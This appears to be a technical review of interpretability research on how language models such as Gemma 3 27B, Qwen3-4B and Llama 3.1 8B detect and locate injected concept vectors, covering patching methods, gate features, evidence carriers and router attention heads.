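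Patching random components is another useful comparison. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models learn rules from examples, compares its chosen attention heads with an equal number of random ones. It also patches the chosen heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but unrelated tokens. An injection study could take activations from a run that injects a random vector of the same length. If the model denies an injection in that run, but patching in the component's output still makes the model answer "yes" in a clean run, the patch is probably disturbing the answer rather than transferring a detection.

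### States that neither run produces

A patched run combines activations that never occurred together, such as an injected residual stream and a clean MLP output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions move activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

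Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a patch produces the expected answer through a route that the network never uses for real examples. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. In natural examples of class A, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third never is. They take an example of class B and add the average difference between the classes. The network then classifies it as A with a score of 0.5, but the first two units are still at zero, so the whole score comes from the third.

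Injection experiments put a model in an unnatural state before any patching begins. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors with the natural changes in activations between prompts. In its two models, the vectors were about 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change (210.80 versus 2.74, and 20.22 versus 0.78). These vectors were for tasks rather than concepts, so the ratios don't apply directly to concept injection. The unnatural state is part of what researchers want to study when they ask how a model reports injections, but whether the same components report anything in normal use is a separate question.

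Researchers can at least check how much a patch changes the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares patched and unpatched activations in Gemma 3 and finds cosine similarities above 0.99 and norm ratios between 0.91 and 1.10. Across trials, the cosine similarity naturally varied from 0.997 to 1.000 and the norm ratio from 0.90 to 1.11. These checks can rule out a large disturbance, but a small change can still activate an inactive unit. Researchers could test for this more directly by looking for units that are active in the patched run but inactive in both original runs.

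### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can have little effect because later components compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for factual recall, where disabling one attention layer increased the effect of another. Heimersheim and Nanda put the share that later layers replace at about 70%. If a component adds 2 logits to "yes" and later layers replace 1.4 of them, ablating the component lowers the "yes" logit by only 0.6.

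Part of this compensation can happen without a backup component. Removing a component may make the residual stream vector shorter, and the final normalization then scales up everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this replaces around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average. The measurements were noisy, and the paper clipped them to between 0% and 100% before averaging.

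Ahmad and colleagues think that most apparent repair has a different explanation. Suppose one component adds 4 logits to "yes" in response to an injection, and a later component always subtracts half of that signal. The net contribution is 2 logits. When the researcher removes the signal, the later component stops subtracting, so its contribution rises from −2 to 0. It looks like a backup that has jumped into action, but it has followed the same rule throughout. They express this rule as

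E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the later component's contribution to the answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a component that works against it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 small units in four models judging whether statements were true or false. Of these, 68 responded to the signal in this way, and 52 of those worked against it. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes. The sample wasn't random, because they chose units linked to words about truth and falsehood. Still, a true-or-false verdict is similar enough to a yes-or-no report that opposing components are a serious possibility in injection experiments.

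A small drop in "yes" after an ablation doesn't prove that the ablated component is unimportant. A researcher could repeat the ablation while holding later components at their values from the injected run. If "yes" then dropped further, changes in the later components had hidden part of the effect.

### The choice of measure

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities or counts of answers because each component adds to the logits. The same contribution can change the probability of a "yes" slightly or substantially, depending on the starting difference between the yes and no logits.

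A swap that lowers the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores from +3 to +0.5 leaves "yes" as the most likely answer, while a swap with a smaller effect, from +0.2 to −0.2, changes the answer to "no". Because detection rates only count answers, they are more reliable for showing whether a whole circuit matters than for showing how much each component contributes.

Logit differences can mislead because damage to the model can by itself raise a strongly negative yes-no difference, as in Godet's confusion account. If the clean run is at −5 and the injected run is at +1, a damaging patch that moves the clean run to −2 would count as half of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits too. If "no" falls sharply while "yes" stays the same, the patch may have removed a default denial or only disrupted the answer. The control questions are needed to distinguish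 these cases.

### Misleading directions

Some studies swap only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can create an effect that swapping the whole activation doesn't have, even though the partial swap seems more precise.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with values (0, 0) in the clean run and (4, 0) in the injected run. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and add the second to the "yes" logit. Swapping the whole injected activation into the clean run gives (4, 0) and doesn't affect the answer. But suppose a researcher swaps only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the runs has a diagonal part of (2, 2), so the clean activation becomes (2, 2) and the "yes" logit rises by 2. The researcher could wrongly conclude that this direction carries the detection signal,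 because it combines the coordinate changed by the injection with the separate coordinate that affects the answer.

A direction chosen by training for its effect on the answer is especially prone to this error. Researchers still disagree about how often the error occurs in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* suggests comparing the result with that of swapping the whole state. At a complete cut, swapping the whole state reproduces exactly the full difference between the runs, so a direction with a larger effect must be adding something that the injection didn't. An effect below that limit can still be an illusion, as it would be in the example if other components carried the real signal. In that case, swapping the full output of the component that contains the direction would reveal the illusion, because the answer wouldn't change.

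## Which components turn detection into a "yes" in Gemma 3 27B?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026, later an ICML poster) is the most detailed attempt so far to trace how an injected vector leads to a "yes". Macar and colleagues swapped activations between injected and clean runs, first for whole MLPs and attention layers and then for features inside the MLPs. They worked mostly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that did best on the task among models of its size. Google has also published tools that split the model's MLPs into features.

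They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4 and collected 100 replies for each. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the replies and counted a detection when a coherent reply claimed an unusual or injected thought.

Gemma detected 38.2% of the injections on average, but few concepts had detection rates near that average. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. The rates for garlic, chocolate and trees were close to 100%, while those for silk, mirrors and irony were zero. The rates for the 55 most detectable concepts are far above the 50% that confusion alone could produce.

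Macar and colleagues report no false positives, but only for prompts that number the trial from 1 to 10. With "Trial 30" in the prompt, Gemma reliably reported a thought about apples. Gemma's "no" in clean runs can therefore depend on small details of the prompt.

### The layer 45 MLP

Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each later MLP, one at a time, with its average from clean runs. Replacing layer 45's output reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. In the sufficiency test, the layer 45 MLP was the only component whose injected output significantly raised detection in clean runs.

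Replacing the output of a whole attention layer made little difference, and none of the 50 attention heads examined helped predict which concepts the model would detect. But Zou and colleagues, using a different task, found heads that affect whether a model reports a change.

Because the clean runs had no detections, the normalized effect of the layer 45 swap is

effect = (24.2 − 39.0) / (0 − 39.0) ≈ 0.38.

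When this MLP's output is set to what it would be without the anomaly, 38% of the detections disappear. Other components must be able to produce the remaining 62%, either as backups or by compensating for the missing output.

The swap removes 38% of detections, but it could remove a much smaller share of the underlying signal. Suppose every concept had the average detection rate and the chance of a detection in a clean run were 0.1%. The injection would then raise the log-odds of detection by about 6.5, and the swap would lower them by 0.7, or 11% of that increase. The real share is unknown because finding no detections in a finite sample of clean runs is consistent with many different probabilities.

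Layer 45 passes the sufficiency test, but that doesn't show that the network detects the injection there, because the layer's output already depends on layers 38 to 44. The test has this limitation for any late component.

In an appendix that repeats the layer tests on other versions of Gemma, Macar and colleagues describe estimating the detection rate without generating and judging new replies, and they probably did the same for the main figures. They multiplied the probability of each possible first token by how often earlier replies beginning with that token had counted as detections, then added up the results. If "Yes" had led to a detection 95% of the time and "No" 1% of the time, a model giving them probabilities of 25% and 75% would score about 24.5%. This method saves a lot of computing, but it misses any change that the swap causes later in the reply.

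### How a transcoder splits up an MLP

An MLP's individual units are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. A transcoder is a second, separately trained network that imitates the MLP with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is an open collection of such tools for the whole Gemma 3 family. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines a transcoder as

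f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where x is the normalized residual stream that enters the MLP, f is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output. The function σ makes the features nonlinear. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the true output.

Each feature has a reading direction, its row in W_enc, and a writing direction, its column in W_dec. We can estimate how one feature affects a later one by taking the dot product of the first feature's writing direction and the later feature's reading direction. If the earlier feature writes in the direction (1, −2) and the later one reads in the direction (3, 2), the dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, so each unit of the earlier feature's activation lowers the later feature's input by 1. This calculation assumes that attention patterns stay fixed and leaves out what the layers in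 between do with the signal.

Macar and colleagues used transcoders with about 262,000 features for each of the 24 layers after the injection. This gave them roughly 6.3 million features in total, so they needed a rule for choosing which to test.

### The features that promote "no"

They scored every feature by how much it pushes directly on the answer:

score = (w · (u_yes − u_no)) × activation,

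where w is the feature's writing direction and u_yes and u_no are the rows for "yes" and "no" in the output matrix. A feature that lowers the yes-no logit difference by 0.3 per unit and has an activation of 10 scores −3. The 200 features with the most negative scores became the candidates for gate features.

The strongest feature is feature 9959 in layer 45 (L45 F9959). In ordinary text, it responds to words just before an emphatic "no", for example in "can't say no" or just before the answer to a customer's question about watermarks. On the detection question, it is most active when there is no injection. Its activation falls as the researchers add the concept vector more strongly, and also when they subtract it, so a plot of activation against injection strength forms an inverted V.

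Another gate, L50 F167, has a sharper inverted V and responds to phrases like "look no further" and "to no avail", which don't deny anything. The gates seem to be features for producing the word "no" that the model also uses when it answers the detection question, so they probably don't represent "no injection is present".

This may help explain how models can detect injected vectors, a puzzle that Lindsey raised. Models never encounter these vectors during training, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey thought the most mundane explanation was a set of narrow circuits, some of them using mechanisms unrelated to introspection. A feature that helps the model say "no" to customers' questions would fit that description.

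To test the gates, Macar and colleagues changed their activations at the last token of the prompt. Their word for one of these changes, "ablating", is confusing here. It usually suggests switching something off, but they use it for setting a feature back to its clean-run value. A gate is highly active in the clean run and suppressed in the injected run, so ablating it turns the "no" back on. The same convention applies to the other features they tested:

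| Features | Detection in injected runs, with clean values restored | Detection in clean runs, with injected values patched in | Forced identification, with clean values restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates (up to 200) | 39.5% → 10.1% | at most 25.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Features promoting "yes" (200) | no meaningful change | near zero | not given |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | 38.6% → 13.8% | about 10.5% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

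These tests used 100 randomly chosen concepts with ten trials each. Restoring the gates removes about 74% of the detections, far more than the swap at layer 45 alone, which makes sense because the gates are spread over layers 45 to 61. In the opposite test, turning down a couple of hundred features that favor "no" is enough to make the model claim an injected thought in up to a quarter of runs where no concept was injected.

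Macar and colleagues picked features whose writing directions push towards "no", so increasing the activation of those features was always likely to produce more denials. But injections also suppress these features enough to affect the answer, which the selection did not guarantee. The result is more convincing because the same tests on the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" had little effect, even though injections activate several of them. Gemma therefore seems to say "yes" mainly because injections weaken the features that push it towards "no".

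The "yes" features might fail partly because the score measures a feature's total push, not how much the injection changes it. A feature that is equally active in both runs can score very high, even though setting it to its clean value does nothing. Ranking features by how much their push changes between the two runs would better identify those that respond to the injection.

*SAE Features Aren't Causal*, a blog post about the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, describes a search that would miss the gates. It looked for features that were more active when the model detected an injection than when it missed one, whereas gates are less active when the model detects something. The search found 11 features, related to concepts such as self-monitoring and uncertainty. Setting all of them to zero left detection at 75%, compared with 70% before, and activating them in clean runs reduced false claims. The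 post is weak evidence about a detection mechanism, however, because the 4B model claimed an injection in 48.9% of clean runs.

The judge could also distort the results for the gates. Since only coherent replies count as detections, an intervention that made Gemma's replies less coherent would lower the detection rate, as would a real loss of the signal. The forced identification rate of 46.2% with the gates restored suggests that Gemma was still writing coherently and had access to the concept. It doesn't show that the effect is specific to questions about injections. Testing that would require applying the same patch to matched factual questions. If the model then began to say that humans can breathe underwater, the gates would be a general "no" mechanism that injections happen to disturb.

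### Hundreds of thousands of weak signals

Macar and colleagues argue that something before the gates must suppress them, because a gate can't produce its inverted V alone. A single transcoder feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so if adding a vector raises that sum, subtracting the vector should lower it. They therefore looked for earlier features that each respond to one direction of disturbance and together suppress the gate.

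A toy gate with two such features shows how this could work. Let s be the injection strength, and let

A = max(0, s), B = max(0, −s), gate = max(0, 10 − 2A − 2B).

| Strength | A | B | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A responds only to positive strengths and B only to negative ones, but the gate falls in both cases. Setting A back to zero at strength 4 would return the gate to 10.

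Macar and colleagues call the real counterparts of A and B evidence carriers. A feature qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- Its activation increases with injection strength.
- It has a nonzero correlation with detection.
- It has a nonzero correlation with forced identification.
- Its writing direction has a negative product with the reading direction of the top gates, so that it pushes them down.

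Hundreds of thousands of features qualify, most of them in the first layers after the injection, with a peak at layer 38. But the conditions are loose. The second and third exclude very few features, because a measured correlation is almost never exactly zero. The other two depend only on signs, and if signs were random, about a quarter of the features that respond to injections would pass. The 441,000 features in the ablation test are 7% of those in the 24 layers. I expect a stricter rule would give a very different number.

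Restoring a small group of carriers to their clean values has only a modest effect on detection. Restoring all 441,000 reduces detection to 13.8%, slightly above the rate after restoring fewer than 200 gates. This is consistent with a network that adds up many weak signals, but removing most of what the MLPs computed about the injection would have roughly the same effect. Forced identification drops by a third in this test, so the intervention also removes some of the information about which concept was injected.

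The effect on the gate itself is better evidence. At strength 4, the gate (L45 F9959) had an activation of roughly 1,700 to 2,300 for the six concepts tested. Restoring all of its carriers to their clean values raised this to between 3,800 and 5,950. Restoring just the top 5% also raised it substantially, while restoring features with weak links to the gate changed almost nothing. The carriers therefore suppress the gate. Other features raise its activation, which falls when the researchers restore them.

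The same thing happened for trees, which the model detected in 97% of trials, and for monuments, which it never detected. The gate was less suppressed for concepts the model tended to miss, and Macar and colleagues conclude that detection fails when the carriers don't suppress the gate enough. That is probably part of the reason, but the correlation between this gate's activation and detection across concepts is only −0.228, or about 5% of the variation. The strongest gate's activation is therefore a weak predictor of whether the model will detect a particular concept.

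I'm also not convinced that an inverted V requires carriers. The MLP receives a normalized residual stream, and normalization alone can produce this shape. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a gate reads the first coordinate. Dividing by the root mean square gives the gate an input of 1.41. Adding either (0, 10) or (0, −10) lengthens the stream, so the gate's input falls to 1.0 in both cases.

Normalization can't be the main explanation, because the gate rises so much when the researchers restore the carriers. If it were, longer concept vectors should also be easier to detect, but the correlation between length and detection is slightly negative (−0.15). The inverted V is also much weaker in the base model, which normalizes its residual stream too. Normalization could still contribute, and repeating the test with the scaling factor held at its clean-run value would show how much.

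Some carriers are tied to one subject, such as a feature for geological terms among the carriers for "granite" and one for astronomy among those for "constellations". Others respond to several concepts. For example, a feature in layer 41 that normally responds to interjections and informal turns of phrase is among the top carriers for "bread", "trees", "monuments" and "constellations".

A geology feature represents geology rather than anomalies, and its link to the gate is a fixed weight that would act the same way if the user had asked about granite. If the circuit detects anomalies, something must distinguish a geology feature that fits the context from one that doesn't. That might be token position. Geology features are normally inactive at the last token of a question about injected thoughts, so any activity there could count as unusual without the network comparing it with anything.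 Measuring the gates after a prompt that mentions granite for ordinary reasons would be a good first test.

Macar and colleagues also used the features to predict how often the model would detect each concept. Feature activations after the injection layer explained 62% of the variation, compared with 44% for the concept vectors, which they take as a sign of nonlinear processing between the injection and the answer. I think this is weak evidence, because some of these features are in the last few layers, where the answer is mostly settled, and I would expect them to predict it better than the original vector does.

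### From "bread" to the answer

Macar and colleagues then tried to trace a single injection through the network without choosing the gates and carriers in advance. Their method, steering attribution, scores each feature by multiplying how much its activation changes as the injection gets stronger by how much the answer changes with that activation. A feature that doesn't respond to the injection or doesn't affect the answer scores near zero.

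In symbols, if L is the measure of the answer, s the injection strength and A the feature's activation, the feature's share of the total effect ΔL is

share = (1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂A)(∂A/∂s) ds,

with the integral running from no injection to full strength. Like integrated gradients, this averages over the whole range.

Suppose an injection raises the yes-no difference by 5 logits, and at some depth its whole effect passes through three places. A gate falls by 6 units. Each unit had lowered the difference by 0.5 logits, so the fall adds 3 logits, or 60% of the effect. A second feature rises by 4 units and adds 0.25 logits per unit, which gives 1 logit, or 20%. The remaining logit, also 20%, comes from activity that the sparse features fail to reproduce. If a food feature caused 4 of the gate's 6 units of decline, the link from the food feature through the gate would carry 4 × 0.5 / 5 = 40% of the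 total effect.

The shares add up to 100% only if every path the signal takes passes through exactly one of the chosen places. Shares from different layers overlap because the same signal passes through one layer after another.

For "bread", Macar and colleagues injected the vector at layer 37 with a strength of 6.1, somewhat higher than in the main experiments. The graph begins with features of the residual stream at that layer, which they read with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits up the stream much as a transcoder splits up an MLP. Some of these features relate to food, including one that normally responds to food preferences and descriptions of meals, while others have no particular connection to it. Both kinds feed into evidence carriers in the middle layers, whose paths meet at L45 F9959. The injection lowers this gate's activation, so the gate contributes less to "no" and "yes"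 becomes more likely.

Adding up the shares by layer again highlights the layer 45 MLP, which has a strong positive share across many concepts. The layer 38 MLP has one for several concepts, as expected if the carriers start at that layer. Attention layers 39 and 61 also have notable shares, even though replacing whole attention layers has little effect. This could be because other layers carry the same signal.

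The paper calls F9959's appearance in this graph independent confirmation of its role, but the confirmation is only partly independent. The method wasn't set up to search for features that promote "no", but both analyses use the same transcoders and favor features with a strong effect on the answer. The graph is also calculated from gradients, so each link is a prediction about what an intervention would do. Macar and colleagues did intervene on the carriers and F9959, and the results agree with the graph, but the fainter links are less certain.

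The carriers don't fully explain how the injection affects the gates. If they did, setting all 441,000 of them to their injected values in a clean run should suppress the gates and produce detections at about the normal rate of 38.6%. The actual detection rate is about 10.5%. Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself, which changes features only at the last token of the prompt. The rest could come from attention, from features that don't meet the four conditions, or from whatever the transcoders don't capture.

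### Would another transcoder find the same circuit?

Macar and colleagues change 200 features by adding vectors to the actual output of the MLPs, so the resulting change in the model's answers is real however good or bad the transcoder is. The transcoder's quality matters for the further claim that Gemma itself computes with these features.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 open transcoders, including some from Gemma Scope 2, and found that many features are close copies of single MLP units, with nearly the same reading and writing directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, such copies make up 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of the activity. The remaining features match poorly with how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, and they vary from one training run to the next. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and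 Piotrowski trained transcoders of about the same size as those in the gate experiments, and only about 8% of the features had a close match in a second run.

The gates are in layers 45 to 61, where copies of single units dominate, so there's a decent chance that F9959 corresponds to something real in the MLP. Comparing its directions with those of the units in layer 45 would settle whether it does, and wouldn't take long.

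I'm less sure about the carriers. A second transcoder would probably divide the same activity into a different set of several hundred thousand features, perhaps with different labels. The general finding that many weak signals in the layers after the injection suppress the gates could well hold anyway, but I'd put much less weight on the identity of any one carrier. Repeating the analysis on the MLP's own units would avoid the problem. This looks feasible because Shabalin and Piotrowski have already adapted the steering attribution method to MLP units in Gemma 3 27B, although they were tracing expressions of distress.

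It is also unclear how far the circuit extends beyond Gemma. Macar and colleagues tested other models' behavior, but they traced features only in versions of Gemma 3 27B, because few open models come with good transcoders. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes the closest parallel, attention heads in fine-tuned models that attend more to an altered token whether the injection is positive or negative. Their response forms a V, while the gate's forms an inverted V. But these are attention heads rather than MLP features, and the models were fine-tuned on a different task, so the resemblance may be limited to the shape of the curve.

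## Which attention heads decide whether a change is reported and where?

In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues traced detection mainly to the MLPs. Zou and colleagues found that attention plays an important role in three smaller models. In their task, 32 attention heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, strongly affect whether the model reports a change. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, strongly affect where the model says the change is. Gate heads are different from the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, which are in its MLPs.

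### Ten words, one of them altered

The prompt lists ten words, each with a label such as "TOKEN 4", and explains that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of them. The model must answer with that word's label or "none". Zou and colleagues add the vector at one word or nowhere and leave the text unchanged. They compare the logits of the eleven permitted answers at the first output position and take the answer with the highest logit as the model's. This method requires no grader, and the model can't infer the injection from its own earlier output because it hasn't written anything yet.

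They tried every layer at eight strengths and kept the best setting for each model: layer 3 in Qwen3-4B, and layer 0 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The added vectors were three, six and five times as long as the residual stream at the altered word. The results are averages over six labeling schemes (digits, letters or number words, each in order or shuffled):

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
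|---|---|---|---|
| Injected runs: right position | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| Injected runs: wrong position | 7.8% | 30.4% | 10.2% |
| Injected runs: "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Clean runs: "none" | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |

When Qwen and Gemma name a position, they are right about 87% of the time, so most of their errors are denials. Llama more often reports a change in the wrong place.

Some of the results behind the averages are poor. With shuffled digits, where the first word might have the label 7, Llama answered "none" in only 4 of 30 clean runs. With shuffled number words, Llama did so in 8 of 30 and Gemma in 15 of 30. Each scheme has only 30 clean prompts, so one answer changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points.

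Llama still does better here than on the yes-no question of Hahami and colleagues, where a general shift in logits could explain its answers. It answers "none" in 62.8% of clean runs and 25.3% of injected ones, and general confusion is unlikely to be the cause. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length, using ordered digits, Llama named a position in 24.9% of runs, compared with 30.0% without injection. Qwen and Gemma didn't react to random vectors either. The models also rarely picked out a word when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the list instead of injecting it (1% to 11% of runs, depending on the model and labels). However, Zou and colleagues had tuned the layer and strength to concept vectors, so random vectors might have more effect at another setting.

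### Whether before where

Zou and colleagues looked for the layers where the model's answer first becomes detectable in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they averaged the stream over injected runs where the model answered with a position and subtracted the average over injected runs where it answered "none". They then checked how closely the stream in other runs, with different concepts and word lists, aligned with the resulting direction. The two kinds of run begin to separate in the middle layers, so the stream there already indicates whether the model will report a position.

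To find the position itself, they used K-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance without using labels. If its ten groups match the ten injection positions, the position must be a prominent feature of the stream. The match improves abruptly at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, layer 17 of 32 in Llama and layer 29 of 48 in Gemma. In all three models, this happens after the first separation has begun.

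I don't put much weight on this order, because the two methods aren't equally sensitive. The first uses labeled runs to find the most informative direction. K-means uses no labels and finds the position only once it accounts for much of the distance between runs. A trained probe might find the position far earlier. In OLMo 3 32B, Rubin and colleagues' probe located the altered sentence almost perfectly at layer 24 of 64, which is 38% of the way through the network. The three jumps come at 53% to 67%.

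### Searching for a set of gate heads

Swapping one head at a time can miss heads that back each other up, so Zou and colleagues searched for whole sets. They looked only at the layers between the first separation and the jump: 17 to 23 in Qwen, 13 to 16 in Llama and 21 to 28 in Gemma. Even this leaves about 10³⁰ ways to choose 32 of the 128 heads in Llama's or Gemma's range. They therefore let an optimization procedure learn the choice:

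1. Give every candidate head a score, and swap the outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads between the clean and injected runs at the last token of the prompt.
2. Measure how far the position labels lead "none".
3. Adjust the scores to increase that lead, or to reduce it, and repeat.

Choosing the top 32 is all or nothing, so there is no gradient to follow. The procedure therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the choice as gradual when calculating the adjustment. The model's own weights stay fixed.

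The lead in step 2 is

lead = τ log [(1/10) Σ exp(o_j / τ)] − o_none,

where o_j is the logit of position label j, and τ is 0.1. With τ this small, the largest logit dominates the sum. If one label has a logit of 3, the other nine have 1 and "none" has 4, the first term is 2.77 and the lead is −1.23.

Zou and colleagues trained two masks per model. The gate-on mask picks heads whose outputs from an injected run, when swapped into a clean run, make the model report a position. The gate-off mask picks heads whose outputs from a clean run, when swapped into an injected run, make the model answer "none". The table shows the results for concepts and words not used in training. An effect of 1 means the swap moved the rate all the way to the other run's rate.

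| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" in injected runs | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same, with clean gate-off heads | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Effect | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Position reports in clean runs | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Same, with injected gate-on heads | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Effect | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

These effects are large, and they carry over to other labels even though Zou and colleagues chose the heads using only ordered digits. On validation data, random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects. When the researchers widened the search in Gemma to layers 12 to 27, at least 27 of the 32 heads in each mask still came from layers 21 to 27.

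The 32 heads are 3% to 4% of the heads in each model, but a quarter of those in the layers searched in Llama and Gemma. Zou and colleagues chose 32 because it was the smallest number they tried at which the selected heads clearly beat random ones in both directions in every model.

The two masks for a model share 16 to 18 heads. Random choices would share 5 to 8, so the overlap isn't due to chance, but nearly half the heads in each mask work in only one direction. I'd therefore treat the masks as good sets of heads for changing the answer, not as a complete inventory of heads with one fixed job.

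### The heads that select a position

Zou and colleagues found the router heads by swapping one head at a time. They replaced each head's output in injected runs with its clean output and measured how many fewer positions the model got right. Replacing most heads made almost no difference. The largest drops came from heads 29 and 31 in layer 24 of Qwen, head 24 in layer 17 of Llama, and heads 1 and 11 in layer 29 of Gemma. These are also the layers where K-means suddenly starts to find the position.

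After an injection, the router heads attend more to the token just after the altered word than to the word itself. In this prompt, that token is usually the word "TOKEN" that introduces the next item. Earlier attention heads must have copied something about the disturbance to that token. This may make the altered item easier to pick out, because nine of the ten following tokens are the same word and differ only in their surroundings.

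Hahami and colleagues had only recorded where heads attend, but Zou and colleagues changed it. They injected at one word and forced the router heads to put all their attention on the token after a different word. Qwen then named the different word in 63.2% of runs and the word that had changed in only 1.6%. The figures were 70.0% and 3.9% for Llama, and 36.0% and 27.6% for Gemma. Router heads can therefore make a model report a change at a word where there was none.

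The result is weaker for Gemma. With ordered digits, it still named the altered word more often than the word its router heads attended to (46.7% against 35.5%), so the position must also reach the answer by other routes.

### Mixing two injections

The crossed experiment tests the gate heads and router heads together. For example, the researchers save one run with an injection at word 2 and another with one at word 7. They then start a clean run and copy in the gate heads' outputs from the first run and the router heads' outputs from the second. If the gate heads determined the position, the model would answer 2.

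| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the router heads' run | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Position from the gate heads' run | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each of the other eight positions | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| "None" | 50% | 26% | 39% |

The position a model reports follows the router heads. Llama gave the gate heads' position no more often than any other wrong position. In all 18 combinations of model and labeling scheme, models gave the router heads' position more often than the gate heads' position, though the margin was sometimes small. With shuffled number words, for example, Gemma gave the router heads' position in 14.9% of runs and the gate heads' position in 7.2%.

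A second set of swaps shows how the two groups affect the decision to report anything. These are the rates of "none" in injected runs:

| Gate heads | Router heads | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| injected | injected | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| injected | clean | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| clean | injected | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| clean | clean | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

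With clean gate heads, the models mostly answer "none" even though the router heads supply a position. Restoring the injected router outputs lowers the rate of "none" by only 6 to 8 points. Information about where the change happened can therefore reach the last token without leading to a report.

However, the comparison is uneven because it sets 32 heads that the researchers trained to affect "none" against one or two that they picked for their effect on the correct position. The groups also aren't independent, since the router heads come later and their queries depend on the gate heads' outputs. When the researchers inject gate outputs into clean runs of Gemma, position reports reach 62.6% if the router heads can respond freely, but 42.7% if the researchers hold them at their clean values. By this measure, about 40% of the gate heads' effect in Gemma passes through the router heads, compared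 with 18% in Qwen and 5% in Llama.

Zou and colleagues take the suppression of reports as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth condition, that the network represents that it is in a state and doesn't just translate the state into a word. The result is evidence against a direct route from the disturbance to a position label. But heads that weigh "none" against the alternatives in any multiple-choice question would produce the same result. To check, researchers could ask the model which of ten words names an animal, and copy the gate heads' outputs from a run on a list without an animal into a run on a list with one. If the model then answered "none", the gate heads would have a much more general function than reporting injections.

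### Why some concepts are easier to locate

Zou and colleagues also asked why the models locate some concepts far better than others. They compared 100 concepts from the top of their ranking with 100 low-ranked ones. With ordered digits, accuracy on the top-ranked and low-ranked concepts was 48.3% and 1.7% for Qwen, 69.3% and 21.0% for Llama, and 83.7% and 18.3% for Gemma. The injected change might be larger for the top-ranked concepts when it reaches the gate heads, or the gate heads might respond to it more strongly.

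A head's attention to an earlier token t depends on the product of the current query and that token's key. An injection can alter both, and the resulting change in the attention score splits exactly into two parts:

Δs_t = (ΔK_t · q′ + K_t · Δq) / √d.

Here q′ is the query in the injected run, K_t is the key in the clean run, and d is the dimension of the head. The first part comes from the altered key and the second from the altered query. For the better concepts, removing the first part from the gate heads lowered accuracy by 4 to 25 percentage points, while removing the second lowered it by 1 to 5.

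The effect of a key change depends on how well it lines up with the query, as well as on its size. If the query is (2, 1), a key change of (4, 3) raises the dot product by 11, but a change of (3, −4) raises it by only 2, although both changes have length 5.

To separate size from alignment, Zou and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the key changes. The largest component produces 65% to 81% of the response. It is only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the better concepts as for the poorer ones, but its projection onto the query is 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. Together, the larger projection and a more consistent focus on the right token make that token's score rise 1.8 to 5.3 times as much. The softmax then magnifies the difference. In Qwen, the score rises by an average of 1.70 for the better concepts and 0.32 for the poorer ones, which multiplies the token's attention weight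 before normalization by about 5.5 and 1.4, respectively.

The results are similar for the second half of a head's computation, in which it combines the values of the tokens it attends to. The five largest components of the value change are at most 1.22 times as large for the better concepts, but they align up to 3.85 times as well with the attention weights. Subtracting these five components from every gate head reduced accuracy on the better concepts from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama. Subtracting all the other components reduced accuracy by no more than four percentage points in any model.

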